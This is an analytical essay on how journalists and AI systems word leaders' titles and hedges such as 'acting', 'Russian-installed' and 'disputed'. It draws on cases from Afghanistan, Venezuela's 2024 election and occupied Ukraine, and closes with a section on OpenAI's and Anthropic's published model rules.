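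### How old titles get into AI answers

A newspaper can tell its staff about a new title on the day it changes, but a language model without web search has only the titles in its training data. If that data ended in June 2025, it would include nearly four years of articles about the Taliban's "acting foreign minister" and nothing about the later order to drop "acting", so the model would write the phrase as readily as "French president".

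Training on later data reduces the problem but may not remove it. A model learns from old and new articles together, and the old ones will outnumber the new for some time after a title changes. Some new articles also keep the old title. If the model mainly reproduces the most common wording, it can keep using "acting" well after Akhundzada's order appears in its training data.

Web search can also bring back an old title. A system that prefers recent, official pages might choose the CIA list, since a government agency updated it months after the order. The date on a page shows when somebody last edited it, not when anyone last checked each title. The system could then cite the page for "acting prime minister", and a reader who followed the link would find those words there.

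Rodríguez could get three different titles this way. The version of ChatGPT that denied the raid on Caracas would give her title as vice-president, because its training data ended before the raid. A model with data up to February 2026 would use "acting president" and might describe the 90-day limit as still in the future. A system that retrieved a ministry statement from August would use "president". Each answer would match its source, but a user in December would have no warning that the first was out of date or that the third used one side's wording.

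The error is hard to spot because only the qualifier has changed. When AI assistants named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office, a reader who looked up the post would have found a different name, but one who looks up Afghanistan's foreign minister will find Muttaqi, with or without "acting". The word also sounds cautious, so readers may assume the system has checked his status. In an answer about a trade deal or a flood, the title only identifies him, so there is little reason to add a warning about it.

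Sources often state when a temporary title should end, which gives an AI system a clue that permanent titles lack. In April, WLRN described both 90-day periods. A system that retrieved that article in December could calculate that both had passed and search for later news. It shouldn't delete "acting" automatically, since Rodríguez kept the title past her deadline. A model without search can't check, but it can write that she was acting president as of early 2026 and that her mandate was due to run out that year.

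## “Taliban-appointed”, “Russian-installed” and “US-backed”

"Acting" implies that someone appointed the leader but doesn't identify who. A writer can add that information by joining the name of a country or movement to a past participle, as in "Taliban-appointed governor", "Russian-installed mayor" or "US-backed president". The first half of the hedge identifies a sponsor and the second half states what the sponsor did, and writers can get either half wrong.

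### What each participle claims

"Appointed" refers to a formal act, such as a decree or a letter of nomination. "Installed" also means that the sponsor imposed its choice on people who had no say. A university can install a new chancellor, but few readers will think of that milder use when they see the verb next to the name of an army. "Backed" indicates support, which could be anything from a friendly statement to the use of an air force, but not who chose the leader.

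| Participle | What the sponsor did | Evidence a writer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed | Gave the leader the post | A decree, a nomination or the sponsor's own account |
| Installed, imposed | Gave him the post and made others accept it | The same, plus signs that nobody there could refuse |
| Led, controlled | Gives him orders | Orders, and a record of obedience |
| Backed, supported | Helps him | An example of the help |
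| Aligned | Perhaps nothing; the two share aims | Public positions |
| Linked | Unclear | Almost any contact |

The vaguest participles can be the most misleading because they are easy to justify. Middle East Eye's *What does 'Iran-linked' even mean?* criticizes news stories for using "Iran-linked", "Iran-backed" and "Iran-aligned" without explaining them. Its examples include coverage of an arson attack on a Jewish ambulance service in London. Many readers of "Iran-linked" will suspect Tehran ordered the attack, but the writer has claimed only some connection.

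Some writers use these participles interchangeably. DW's *Taliban install new diplomat without telling Germany* (2026) uses "install" in its headline and "appointed" in its text. DawatMedia24's *Germany Refuses to Recognize Taliban-Appointed Envoy at Afghan Embassy in Berlin* calls the same diplomat "Kabul-backed" in its first sentence. His only claim to the post came from Kabul, whereas "backed" suits someone with a claim of his own that Kabul supports.

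### Which Afghan diplomat?

The Berlin case shows why "Taliban-appointed" can be necessary. In July 2025 Germany let two Taliban representatives work as consular staff and help with deportations. The following March, the broadcaster ARD reported that one of them had secretly taken over the embassy and was signing as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who heads a mission without an ambassador. A man appointed by Ashraf Ghani's government before 2021 stayed on as a figurehead. The German foreign ministry replied that nobody had notified it of any change and that it still dealt with Ghani's appointee, according to KabulNow's *Germany Rejects Taliban Move to Take Control of Afghanistan Embassy in Berlin* (2026).

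"The Afghan chargé d'affaires in Berlin" could therefore have meant either man. Adding "Taliban-appointed" shows which one the writer means, and people on both sides can accept the label as true.

The same ambiguity exists in other capitals. China accepted a Taliban-appointed ambassador in December 2023, according to The Diplomat's *Taliban Government Severs Ties With 14 Afghan Diplomatic Missions* (2024). But Amu TV, an Afghan news channel, reported that the overthrown republic's diplomats still held Afghanistan's seats at the United Nations in New York and Geneva in early 2025. "Afghan diplomats" in Beijing and New York therefore represented rival governments.

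Afghans renewing a passport abroad have a practical reason to care which government their consul answers to. In July 2024 the Taliban announced that they would not honour passports and visas issued by diplomats associated with the old government, including those at missions in London and Berlin, according to ABC News' *The Taliban disavows some Afghan diplomatic missions abroad*.

In January 2026 Mufti Noor Ahmad Noor arrived in Delhi as the first Taliban-appointed head of the Afghan embassy. The Independent's *First Taliban-appointed diplomat arrives in India to take charge of Delhi embassy* reports that officials said existing staff would keep their jobs and the republic's flag would keep flying, although they might review this once he took charge. "Taliban-appointed" was therefore accurate for Noor but not for most of his new colleagues. India's foreign ministry spokesman avoided the question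 by saying that "the Afghan side" had sent a diplomat, a phrase that Amu TV's *India confirms Taliban-appointed diplomat begins role in New Delhi* quotes under a clearer headline.

A writer can also use an accurate participle but obscure who the sponsor is. *Kuwait hands over embassy to Afghan gov't*, a June 2026 report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes the new head of mission as "appointed by the Afghan government" and never mentions the Taliban. Writing "Kabul" is less partisan but no clearer. Rahmati (2026), in *Taliban Appoint Four More Diplomats to Germany*, reported new nominations for Berlin and Bonn that November, but the headline above the article itself has "Kabul" instead of "Taliban".

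"Appointed" shows only who gave a diplomat his post, and his loyalties may have changed since. ARD reported that the Taliban had meant to recall Ghani's appointee from Berlin, but he persuaded them that they still needed his experience. Some of the republic's diplomats in Europe, especially in Spain, also cooperate with the Taliban on consular services, according to TRT World's *Afghanistan’s Embassy in Uzbekistan transferred to Taliban administration*. When a story is about whose orders an embassy follows, the reporter needs to state that separately from how the diplomat was appointed.

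TRT World's account of the handover in Tashkent is a good model of even wording. It describes the departing envoy as Ghani's appointee and his successor as the Taliban's in one sentence. If it had labelled only the successor, readers might have taken his predecessor for the real ambassador.

The hedge is much less useful inside Afghanistan. The Taliban appoint every provincial governor there, so calling one of them "the Taliban-appointed governor of Herat" doesn't distinguish him from the others. An article that has already explained who runs the country can call him "the governor". If it keeps repeating "Taliban-appointed", readers will probably take the phrase as a comment on his right to govern.

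### "US-backed" and the sponsors nobody mentions

"US-backed" was true of Juan Guaidó, but it named only one of the more than fifty governments that recognised him. It also left out that the National Assembly had made him its president before any of those governments recognised him. A reader could easily conclude that Washington had picked him.

Nicolás Maduro also had foreign supporters, including Russia, China and Cuba, but the labels that Common Dreams, the Washington Free Beacon and CNN gave him in 2019 didn't mention any of them. Three labels can't show how the press in general behaved, and the articles may have discussed his allies. But Common Dreams fails the reversal test, because both men had foreign support and it included a sponsor only in Guaidó's label, "Washington-backed".

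An editor could reply that American support mattered more to Guaidó than Russian support did to Maduro, who had the army. That is a good reason to mention the United States in a story about Guaidó's control of Citgo, which depended on American recognition, but a weaker one in a report on a rally in Caracas. A general profile of the dispute should name both men's foreign supporters or neither's.

Delcy Rodríguez's case tests whether writers who called Guaidó "US-backed" apply the label consistently. It now fits her too, because Washington has recognised her and taken her side in court. "US-installed" would go beyond the public evidence. American forces removed Maduro, but a Venezuelan court gave her his powers, and she was already his vice-president. Proof that Washington had chosen her before the raid would strengthen the case for "installed".

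Naming a leader's sponsor may be unnecessary even when the label is accurate. DW calls Ghani "US-backed" while explaining why the Taliban distrusted a diplomat he had appointed, and the label helps explain that distrust. The ABC News report on passports calls his government the "former Western-backed administration". "Former" was enough to identify it, and "Western-backed" may suggest to readers that it had no support of its own.

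### Officials in occupied Ukraine

When Russian troops occupied parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in 2022, Moscow replaced elected representatives with its own appointees, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. It picked Vladimir Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson city, to run the Kherson region, according to the reference site Planet Rulers. Ukrainian forces retook the city that November, and Saldo kept only the part of the region that Russian troops still held.

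The argument that "installed" is accurate rests on these events. Russia chose the officials, so "backed" is too weak. Its army had just captured the territory, so residents and elected councils had no real chance to refuse them. Saldo's loss of Kherson city also suggests that his authority depended on Russian soldiers. Anyone who denies that Russia imposed him has to deny public events, so a Russian objection to the word shouldn't decide the matter.

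A vote under military occupation doesn't change how officials first got their posts. Moscow can cite the local elections it held in the occupied territories in September 2023, but the occupiers had already appointed the "authorities" on the ballot, as *Mariupol is Putin’s blueprint for occupation*, from the Ukrainian institute USCC, points out. A report on the vote itself should include who organised it and under what conditions.

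News organisations have adopted similar wording in different ways, and the Kyiv Independent did so through a written rule. Its 2022 editorial, *Stop using Russia’s propaganda language to talk about its war in Ukraine*, rejects "pro-Russian officials" as a term for governors, mayors and prosecutors in occupied areas and prescribes "Russian-installed proxies". The editors defend this wording as factual and deny that their nationality influenced it. "Installed" is easier to defend as factual than "proxies", which also means that the officials act on Moscow's behalf.

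The Associated Press has published a relevant principle, although it covers datelines, the place names that open news stories, rather than titles. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the agency's standards editor, Tom Kent, explained in *Datelines from Crimea* that datelines "should reflect the facts on the ground", so the agency replaced "SEVASTOPOL, Ukraine" with "SEVASTOPOL, Crimea". Kent ruled out "Russia" even if Moscow completed the annexation, because Crimea has no land border with Russia.

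The Associated Press has varied its wording for officials. In 2022 it referred to "officials it [the Kremlin] installed there". A mid-2025 report in The Annapurna Express, *Russia says Moscow now occupies all of Ukraine’s Luhansk region*, has "a Russia-appointed official in Ukraine's occupied Luhansk region". The later wording gives readers nearly the same information, because "occupied" explains how Russia was able to make the appointment.

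Outlets that cover Russia closely tend to use stronger participles. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Build State Media Ecosystem in Occupied Ukraine* (2023) alternates between "Russian-installed" and "Moscow-installed" authorities. RFE/RL, which the US government funds, has used "Russian-installed occupation officials" and "Moscow-imposed court" for Crimea.

Ukrainian officials have mostly complained that foreign wording is too weak. In May 2022 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Oleg Nikolenko, asked Reuters to replace "pro-Moscow Kherson region" with "Russian-occupied Kherson region" (LB.ua, 2022). He had a strong case, because "pro-Moscow" attributes the occupiers' loyalties to the people living under them. In July he objected to the phrase "Russian-backed Ukrainian separatists" in an AFP report, saying it presented an invasion as an internal conflict (Ukrainska Pravda, 2022).

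The AFP phrase concerned the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that were occupied earlier, where it is harder to choose the right participle. Niland, in *Why Does the Press Still Take Moscow at Its Word?*, argued before the 2022 invasion that "Russian-backed" played down Moscow's role. He preferred "Russian-led", and thought "Russian forces" was even better, because the direction, weapons and manpower came from Russia. BOOM notes that many of the fighters, and the leaders Denis Pushilin and Leonid Pasechnik, were Ukrainian. Their nationality doesn't show who gave the orders, so it is a poor argument for "backed", but it makes "Russian forces" too simple.

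The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, goes further in its glossary and says that members of these administrations are "collaborators, not officials". Ukraine prosecutes collaborators for treason, so a reporter who uses the word for everyone in an occupied town hall is pronouncing them guilty. A reporter who writes "Russian-installed" describes how they were appointed and leaves the question of guilt to a court.

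### Do writers save "installed" for enemies?

Critics of Western coverage can accept the account of Kherson above and still object that journalists don't use "installed" for comparable American actions. Iraq is probably the best test. In July 2003 the American-led occupation authority chose the members of an Iraqi Governing Council, which reporters often called "US-appointed". As in Kherson, an occupying power had picked local officials, and Iraqis had not voted for the council.

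The United States had overthrown a dictatorship and did not annex Iraq, whereas Russia displaced elected officials and claimed their territory as its own. These differences are important in judging the two occupations, but they don't show that Iraqis had any more power to refuse the appointments. A writer who chooses "installed" for Saldo because residents couldn't refuse him should also be willing to use it for the council.

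NPR has shown a similar reluctance to use the word "assassination". In a column for NPR (2026), its public editor, Kelly McBride, wrote that the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a joint US-Israeli attack clearly met the Associated Press Stylebook's definition of the term. NPR had used it only a few times, and its standards staff said that a military strike should not count as an assassination. That rule is fair if NPR also applies it to Russian strikes, which readers can check only by comparing its coverage of Russian and US-Israeli attacks.

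Other complaints about uneven labels are weaker. Fair Observer's *How to Tell Between an Iranian “Proxy” and an Ally* (2024) argues that if Hamas and Hezbollah are Iran's proxies, European countries could just as reasonably be called America's. The comparison ignores how often European governments refuse American requests, but it does give journalists a reason to show that Iran gives the orders. Responsible Statecraft's *Iranian weapons are more newsworthy than Made in USA killers* (2023) counted 215 pieces on Iranian drones in Ukraine in three American newspapers over about six months. The count covers weapons rather than leaders, and it is evidence of a double standard only when compared with a matching count for American arms in a comparable war.

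Some critics name the sponsors they think others leave out. *Reporting on Palestine & Israel*, a guide from the journalists' association AMEJA, refers to the "U.S.-backed Israeli war on Gaza". Naming a sponsor can correct an imbalance or create a new one. Common Dreams (2022) wrote of "Russia-aligned separatists" in Donbas and the "US-backed overthrow" of Ukraine's government in 2014. Both sponsors appear, but "aligned" reduces Russia's part in the fighting to a shared outlook, while "backed" implies active US help.

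Inconsistent use elsewhere doesn't make "Russian-installed" false in Kherson, but it gives a newsroom reason to review its older coverage and decide which participle to use for both Russia and the United States. If its editors can't agree to write "US-installed" about Iraq in 2003, they can use "appointed" in both cases and add that the territory was under occupation.

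## “Disputed”, and clauses such as “whom the electoral council declared winner”

"Russian-installed" suits an official who never faced a free vote, but not Nicolás Maduro in his third term, because he stood in an election in July 2024 and the electoral council declared him the winner. Writers mostly used one of two alternatives. From "disputed" or "contested", readers learn that somebody objects to the result, but not who, why or with what evidence. An attributive clause such as "whom the electoral council declared winner" lets readers weigh the claim by its source, provided they know something about the council.

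### What the council announced and what it withheld

Venezuelans vote on electronic machines. After the polls close, each machine prints a tally sheet with every candidate's votes, according to ABC News' *Little-known paper sheets are key to declaring victory in Venezuela's election*. Party representatives at the polling station get copies, and officials keep another. The machine also sends its result to the National Electoral Council. A false national total should therefore be easy to expose.

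The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024), by four specialists whom the electoral council had invited, states that the transmission of results stopped abruptly in the hours after voting ended on 28 July. Shortly after midnight the council's president, Elvis Amoroso, blamed a cyberattack for the delay and read out a result. The council announced a second result on 2 August, the day the opposition released its scans of the tally sheets.

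| | Council, 29 July | Council, 2 August | Opposition's tally sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling stations covered | 80% | About 97% | 81.7% |
| Maduro | 5,150,092 (51.2%) | 6,408,844 (51.95%) | 3,241,461 (30.4%) |
| Edmundo González | 4,445,978 (44.2%) | 5,326,104 (43.18%) | 7,156,462 (67.1%) |
| Results by polling station | Not published | Not published | Published |

The council called Maduro's lead irreversible on the first night. *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), by the Carter Center, an American election-monitoring organisation, points out that he was then 704,114 votes ahead, with about 2.3 million still to count.

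The first set of figures is also suspicious. With 462,704 votes for other candidates, the total comes to 10,058,774. Of that total, 51.2 percent is 5,150,092.3 and 44.2 percent is 4,445,978.1, which match the announced counts when rounded to whole votes. Real counts rarely fall so close to a percentage with one decimal place, and the odds of both doing so by chance are about one in 100 million. Somebody probably started with rounded percentages and calculated the votes from them. The percentages could still have been true, so this doesn't show who won, but it suggests that Amoroso was not reading out a count.

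The council cancelled three audits that could have tested its account. The UN experts wrote that announcing an outcome without details or tabulated results "has no precedent in contemporary democratic elections". On 22 August the electoral chamber of the Supreme Court upheld Maduro's victory after a review that no opposition or independent observers watched. It ordered the council to publish the results in its gazette, but the council still hadn't done so two years after the election, according to Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026).

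### How strong the tally sheets are

The news agency AP (2024) decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 of the opposition's scans and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. It cautioned that it could not verify the sheets' authenticity. The UN experts looked at a small sample and found all the security features of the originals, but did not check the vote totals.

The Carter Center compared the opposition's typed-up data with the photographs for 100 randomly chosen polling stations and found no discrepancies. It also examined some paper originals and concluded that the sheets were real. It then made the most generous assumption possible for Maduro, that every registered voter at the missing stations had voted for him. That would have given him another 3,576,544 votes, but González led by 3,915,001 and would still have won with 50.2 percent.

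The missing sheets can't explain the gap between the two counts, because the sheets from four-fifths of the polling stations already show over 7 million votes for González, while the council credited him with 5.3 million from nearly all of them. Either the sheets or the official figures are false. The government said the opposition had forged the sheets, but gave no evidence. The Carter Center found the forgery claim implausible, partly because the photographs varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of volunteers using their own phones.

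Foreign governments took more than two positions. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba congratulated Maduro, while Brazil, Colombia and Mexico asked for the detailed results. The European Union did not recognise the official outcome, as ČT24 noted. On 1 August the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that González had won the most votes, and in November the United States recognised him as president-elect, according to Ya Libnan's *Venezuelans already chose. Washington must decide whose side it is on* (2026). Dividing governments into those that recognised Maduro and those that recognised González misplaces the ones that rejected one claim without accepting the other.

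### Five versions of one sentence

Suppose that Maduro had signed an oil contract in March 2025. A reporter could have identified him in at least five ways.

| Version | Asserts | Omits | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "President Nicolás Maduro signed the contract." | He is president | That anyone denies it | Nobody seriously doubts his title |
| "Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's disputed president, signed the contract." | Somebody objects to his title | Who objects, why and with what evidence | Both sides have a case |
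| "Nicolás Maduro, whom the electoral council declared winner of the 2024 election, signed the contract." | What the council did | The unpublished results and the tally sheets | A competent body counted the votes |
| "Nicolás Maduro, whom the government-controlled electoral council declared winner of the 2024 election, signed the contract." | What the council did and who controls it | The same | The council announced what the government wanted |
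| "Nicolás Maduro, whom the electoral council declared winner of the 2024 election without publishing results by polling station, and who lost by more than two to one on tally sheets that the opposition published from 82 percent of stations, signed the contract." | The official claim, the gap in its support and the rival evidence | The court ruling for Maduro and the forgery allegation | González won |

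The "disputed" version raises doubt but adds the least information relative to that doubt. A minister and a González voter could both accept "whom the electoral council declared winner", but a reader who knows nothing about the council may treat its declaration as final. The longest version also suggests who won, though it gives readers evidence they can check. It is too long to use twice, and it leaves out that Maduro controlled the government, which an investor would want to know.

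Hostile wording does not replace these hedges. The day after the vote, WLRN (2024) listed coercion and suppression among Maduro's tactics and said that they "seem to have tipped the balance in his favor". This wording criticizes Maduro but still implies that he got more votes.

### “Declared”, "certified", "said" and "claimed"

"Declared" suits an electoral council because declaring a winner is part of its job. The verb describes an official act without implying that the count was right or wrong.

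"Certified" casts less doubt, since readers will assume somebody checked the total against the records. VOA (2024) wrote that the "government-aligned" council "certified" the vote for Maduro. "Government-aligned" gives readers a reason to distrust the council, but "certified" makes its result sound verified. "Announced" would have been safer, because the council had not shown anyone outside it the records behind the result.

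"Said" works well for details that a writer can't confirm. The UN experts reported that the council based its second result on "what it said were" 96.97 percent of the polling results. They also wrote that Amoroso had "orally announced" the first result. The word "orally" shows readers that no documents came with the figures.

"Claimed" casts the most doubt of the four, and Wikipedia's editors have replaced it with "stated" for that reason. In AP's *Maduro declared winner in Venezuela's presidential election, opposition contests results* (2024), the opposition "claimed victory" after the government had "declared" Maduro the winner. An editor could defend the different verbs because Venezuelan law empowers the council, not political parties, to declare a winner. But AP named the government rather than the council, which weakens that defence.

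The defence doesn't work at all for DW, which reported in August that the opposition "claims to have tally sheets" showing a González victory. The scans had been online for at least a week. DW could have written that the opposition had published sheets which it said came from the voting machines, since only their origin was still in doubt.

A writer can also use the same verb for both sides. ABC News' *Entrenched incumbent Maduro is declared winner of Venezuela's disputed presidential election* reported that the opposition and Maduro had "both claimed victory", then described the council's formal declaration separately. This preserves the legal difference between the claims without casting doubt on only one side.

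### Which body, and who controls it

In many countries, people trust the electoral commission, and its announcement settles who won. A reader from one of those countries will trust "Venezuela's National Electoral Council" in the same way. Naming the council without describing it can therefore lend Maduro's claim an authority that the council no longer had in Venezuela.

The council's five members took office in August 2023, after their predecessors resigned early. Most of the people the Carter Center spoke to thought that almost all the new members had links to the government. Amoroso, the council's head, had come from the comptroller general's office, which can bar politicians from standing. In June 2024 the member whom observers considered closest to the opposition complained that the five had not met for more than two months and that Amoroso was deciding alone. If that continued until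 July, even "the council declared" attributes the announcement to too many people, and "the head of the electoral council announced" is more accurate.

Reporters dealt with this by labelling the council. ABC News called it "loyal to Maduro's ruling party", AP called it "governmental" and VOA called it "government-aligned". All three labels are defensible, but they can bias a sentence that doesn't also label the other side's source. "The government-controlled council declared Maduro the winner, but tally sheets show that he lost" omits that his opponents collected the sheets. AP's headline avoided this by calling them "opposition-provided".

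Such labels may influence readers less than editors expect. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which marking tweets as coming from state-affiliated media did not change how accurate American readers thought the tweets were. However, a tag on a tweet is easier to overlook than an adjective in a sentence, and the experiment didn't test clauses about electoral councils.

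A fact usually works better than an adjective. Maduro's supporters can dispute that the council is "government-controlled", but not that it failed to publish results by polling station. Some of his former allies accept that this is a problem. Elías Jaua, a former vice-president, admitted in November 2026 that the council had been unable to justify the results (Diaz, 2026, *Elías Jaua admite que “no se pudieron explicar ni argumentar” los resultados*). "Whom the electoral council declared winner without publishing detailed results" therefore passes the acceptance test and gives readers a reason to doubt the result.

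### Does "disputed" create a false balance?

Critics made this complaint about "disputed" well before the Venezuelan election. When Twitter used the word on Donald Trump's posts about his defeat in 2020, Inkstick Media objected that the label made it sound "as though the truth of the matter is somehow unknowable". Applied to Maduro, the objection rests on four premises:

1. The evidence points strongly to a González victory.
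2. "Disputed" is as true of a lopsided case as of an even one, since it takes only one objector.
3. Readers who see the word without the evidence will assume that both sides have a reasonable case.
4. That assumption helps Maduro, who already held the office and needed only to keep the question open.

If all four hold, a writer who knows the evidence and writes only "disputed" misleads readers in Maduro's favour.

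The first premise has critics. The American National Lawyers Guild faulted the Carter Center for demanding detailed results less than 24 hours after the polls closed, and said the center's leadership had moved to the right. Neither point affects what the tally sheets show. The Venezuelan politician Claudio Fermín made a more relevant argument in Caraota Digital's *El video viral de Claudio Fermín sobre las elecciones presidenciales del 28Jul* (2026). He said that Maduro was the winner in legal and administrative terms, because the council and the court had said so and the opposition never submitted its sheets to either. This could affect who was entitled to the office under Venezuelan law, but not how many people voted for González.

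Fuenmayor Toro (2026), in *The Indisputable Questions That Must Be Answered by the Venezuelan Opposition*, asked how sheets issued by a fraudulent council could prove anything. People can distrust the council's announcement and still trust the voting machines. The machines printed their sheets at the polling stations before Amoroso announced anything, and all the parties that the Carter Center met before the vote were satisfied with them. Fuenmayor Toro also puts the opposition's share of the sheets at 30 percent, but the opposition published more than 80 percent.

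Salgado's *Exaliado de Maduro reveló detalles de las irregularidades en las elecciones* reports that Juan Barreto, a former mayor of Caracas who once belonged to Maduro's movement, says he handled 42 percent of the sheets and that Maduro lost. Barreto had backed another candidate in 2024, so his account adds only a little to the sheets themselves, and the first premise holds without it.

The third premise is the weakest. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) tested whether warning tags changed how people judged false headlines. VTDigger (2017) reported early figures from just under 3,000 participants. Slightly more than a quarter thought an untagged false headline was accurate, compared with 19 percent when it was tagged "disputed" and 16 percent when it was tagged "rated false". Many readers evidently took "disputed" as a warning about the claim rather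 than a sign that the evidence was evenly balanced.

This suggests that the noun after "disputed" matters. "Maduro's disputed victory" casts doubt on his claim, so it probably warns readers much as the tag did. "Venezuela's disputed election" casts doubt on the whole event and favours neither candidate. The false-balance objection is stronger against the second phrase, which is the one headlines tend to use. This is a guess, though, because none of the participants read about leaders' titles.

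Defenders of "disputed" have a good reply: a leader's title is a poor place for a finding about who won. Readers need to know who reached the finding and how, and an adjective can't convey either. "Venezuela's defeated president" would correct the false balance, but readers would have to take the writer's word for it, and the phrase would bring up the election again even in stories about floods or football. The finding belongs in its own sentence, with an account of the tally sheets and the council's missing results.

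The reply works only if the writer includes that sentence. bne IntelliNews' *Carter Center's final report backs claims of opposition win in Venezuelan disputed* (2025) kept "disputed" in its headline but put the Carter Center's conclusion beside it, so readers could see that the evidence was not even. A photo caption or one-line answer with room only for "disputed" gives readers nothing to correct the impression that it was. In those cases, "declared winner without detailed results" is better.

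Whether "disputed" is enough also depends on when it is written. On 29 July 2024 a careful reporter could write little more, because outsiders had not yet examined the tallies that María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, said she had from about 40 percent of ballot boxes. By the end of that week AP had counted millions of votes from scans of the tallies, and reporters who still used "disputed" alone were leaving out the most important news about the election.

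### When only a loser without evidence objects

Trump lost the 2020 American presidential election and said that fraud had denied him victory. State officials published the results in detail, and courts rejected his side's attempts to overturn them. "The disputed 2020 election" is literally true, because Trump disputed it. But if an objection were enough to justify the word "disputed", any loser could make it apply by refusing to concede.

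The reversal test requires the same wording only in similar cases, so a newspaper that used "disputed" for both countries would not pass it just by treating both official winners alike. The evidence in the two cases differs. In Venezuela, officials withheld the detailed count and the challenger published one. In the United States, officials published the count, and the challenger had no evidence of fraud that could have changed it. "The 2020 election, which Trump falsely says was stolen" correctly places the doubt on Trump's claim rather than on the result.

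Twitter attached its warning to Trump's claims rather than to the election, but the warning was weakly worded. On a post of 5 November 2020, Twitter warned that some or all of the content "is disputed and might be misleading" (quoted in Boston University's *POV*, 2020). By then the dispute was between a candidate and the officials counting the votes, and Twitter did not say in the label which of them had the evidence.

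Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested "disputed" tags on Trump's posts and found little or no change in what people believed about election fraud. The tags made people who had voted for a third party or not at all slightly less likely to accept the false claims, barely affected Biden voters, and backfired among some Trump supporters. The experiment did not compare "disputed" with "false", according to PsyPost, so it can't show whether a plainer word would have worked better.

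Attributive clauses are no safer for Biden. "Joe Biden, whom election officials declared winner" is accurate, and a Trump supporter could accept it. But readers will wonder why the writer credits the officials instead of saying that Biden won, and may conclude that the writer has doubts. This kind of clause is unfair to Biden, whose title needed no hedge, though it is rather generous to Maduro. If the writer needs to mention how Biden became president, "who won by 306 electoral votes to 232" is shorter and gives readers the result.

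## What AI developers ask of their models, and what tests of AI answers show

How a chatbot refers to a leader depends partly on rules its developer has written. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. The rules discussed here cover honesty, politics and caveats in general, so applying them to titles takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's rules

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior." The *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, placing root-level rules above defaults that users or developers (businesses that build products on the model) can override.

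"Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" are the two defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec that matter for titles. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both as user-level rules in the early 2025 edition. OpenAI announced that edition in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), where it asked models to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda.

Because objectivity is a default, a business can probably change it. A Venezuelan state broadcaster could tell a news assistant built on an OpenAI model to write "President Maduro", and an exile newspaper could tell its own to write "the dictator". Someone who uses ChatGPT without such instructions should get neutral wording.

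People still disagree about what counts as neutral. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. A hedge on a title adds a little context, and people who disagree about Venezuela also disagree about whether that context is important.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change matters when a user asks "What did President González sign last week?", because the question assumes that González is president. The second could help with titles that lapsed after a model was trained.

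### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's main text is *Claude’s Constitution*, a long document addressed to its model, Claude. It describes honesty as close to an absolute rule. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should avoid creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature" and similar methods.

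That list covers many of the problems a hedge can cause. Under these rules, the fact that Guaidó declared himself president is not enough to justify calling him "self-declared president."

Anthropic also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. If an electoral council, which is such a body, announces a winner but withholds the detailed count, Claude shouldn't rely on the announcement alone when telling a user who won.

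The constitution treats giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people as "epistemic cowardice", a violation of honesty. It also lists excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the habits that make Claude less useful.

A second text is the *system prompt* for Anthropic's own apps, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The version dated 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to treat politicians on every side with the same willingness, effort and tone, and to let its answers differ "only where the facts differ". This instruction is close to the reversal test. The prompt also tells Claude to state settled facts plainly, add no verdict on what is "genuinely contested", and keep caveats brief.

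The prompt also covers lapsed titles. When someone asks about a current officeholder, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search.

### Where the instructions pull apart

Suppose a user asks Claude who Nicolás Maduro is. Under its system prompt, Claude describes his background, positions, statements and actions, and leaves out his critics' and supporters' arguments unless the user asks for them. Claude's constitution says it should volunteer information the user would want, and most people would want to know that the published tally sheets show Maduro losing the 2024 election.

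The tally sheets are part of what happened in the election, and outside experts have examined them. One could call them an argument from Maduro's critics, since the opposition collected them, but a model that left them out to avoid sounding critical would mislead the user about how he kept his office. The honesty rule should decide this case, because Anthropic ranks the constitution above its other guidance.

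The phrase "genuinely contested" is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether the result of Venezuela's 2024 election is contested or settled. Maduro's ministers contest it, but if every objection counted as a genuine contest, a model's answers would also have to hedge the result of the 2020 American election. Judging by the evidence avoids this problem. A model's answers can then state plainly that the available count shows a González victory, while still treating the separate question of who was legally president as contested.

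Length is another source of conflict. Anthropic asks Claude for concise answers, but lets it decline to give a one-word answer about a contested figure and explain why the question needs a longer one. "Who is Venezuela's president?" can be answered in one sentence, without a refusal: "Delcy Rodríguez has governed since January 2026, as acting president under a court order."

The system prompt also requires a caveat that might count as unnecessary under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If a user asks for the best case that Guaidó was the lawful president, Claude should make it and then end with the opposing view, even when it agrees with the case. A law student who asked for one side of a moot court argument may find that ending useless. Anthropic presumably requires it because others will read the text without knowing what the student asked for.

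### Is a bare title dishonest?

A strict reader of these rules could argue that a model should never have written "President Maduro signed the contract" about a contract signed in March 2025:

1. A model should sincerely assert only what it believes.
2. The sentence asserts that Maduro is president.
3. Being president means being entitled to the office.
4. The model doesn't believe that Maduro was entitled to it.
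5. The sentence is therefore dishonest.

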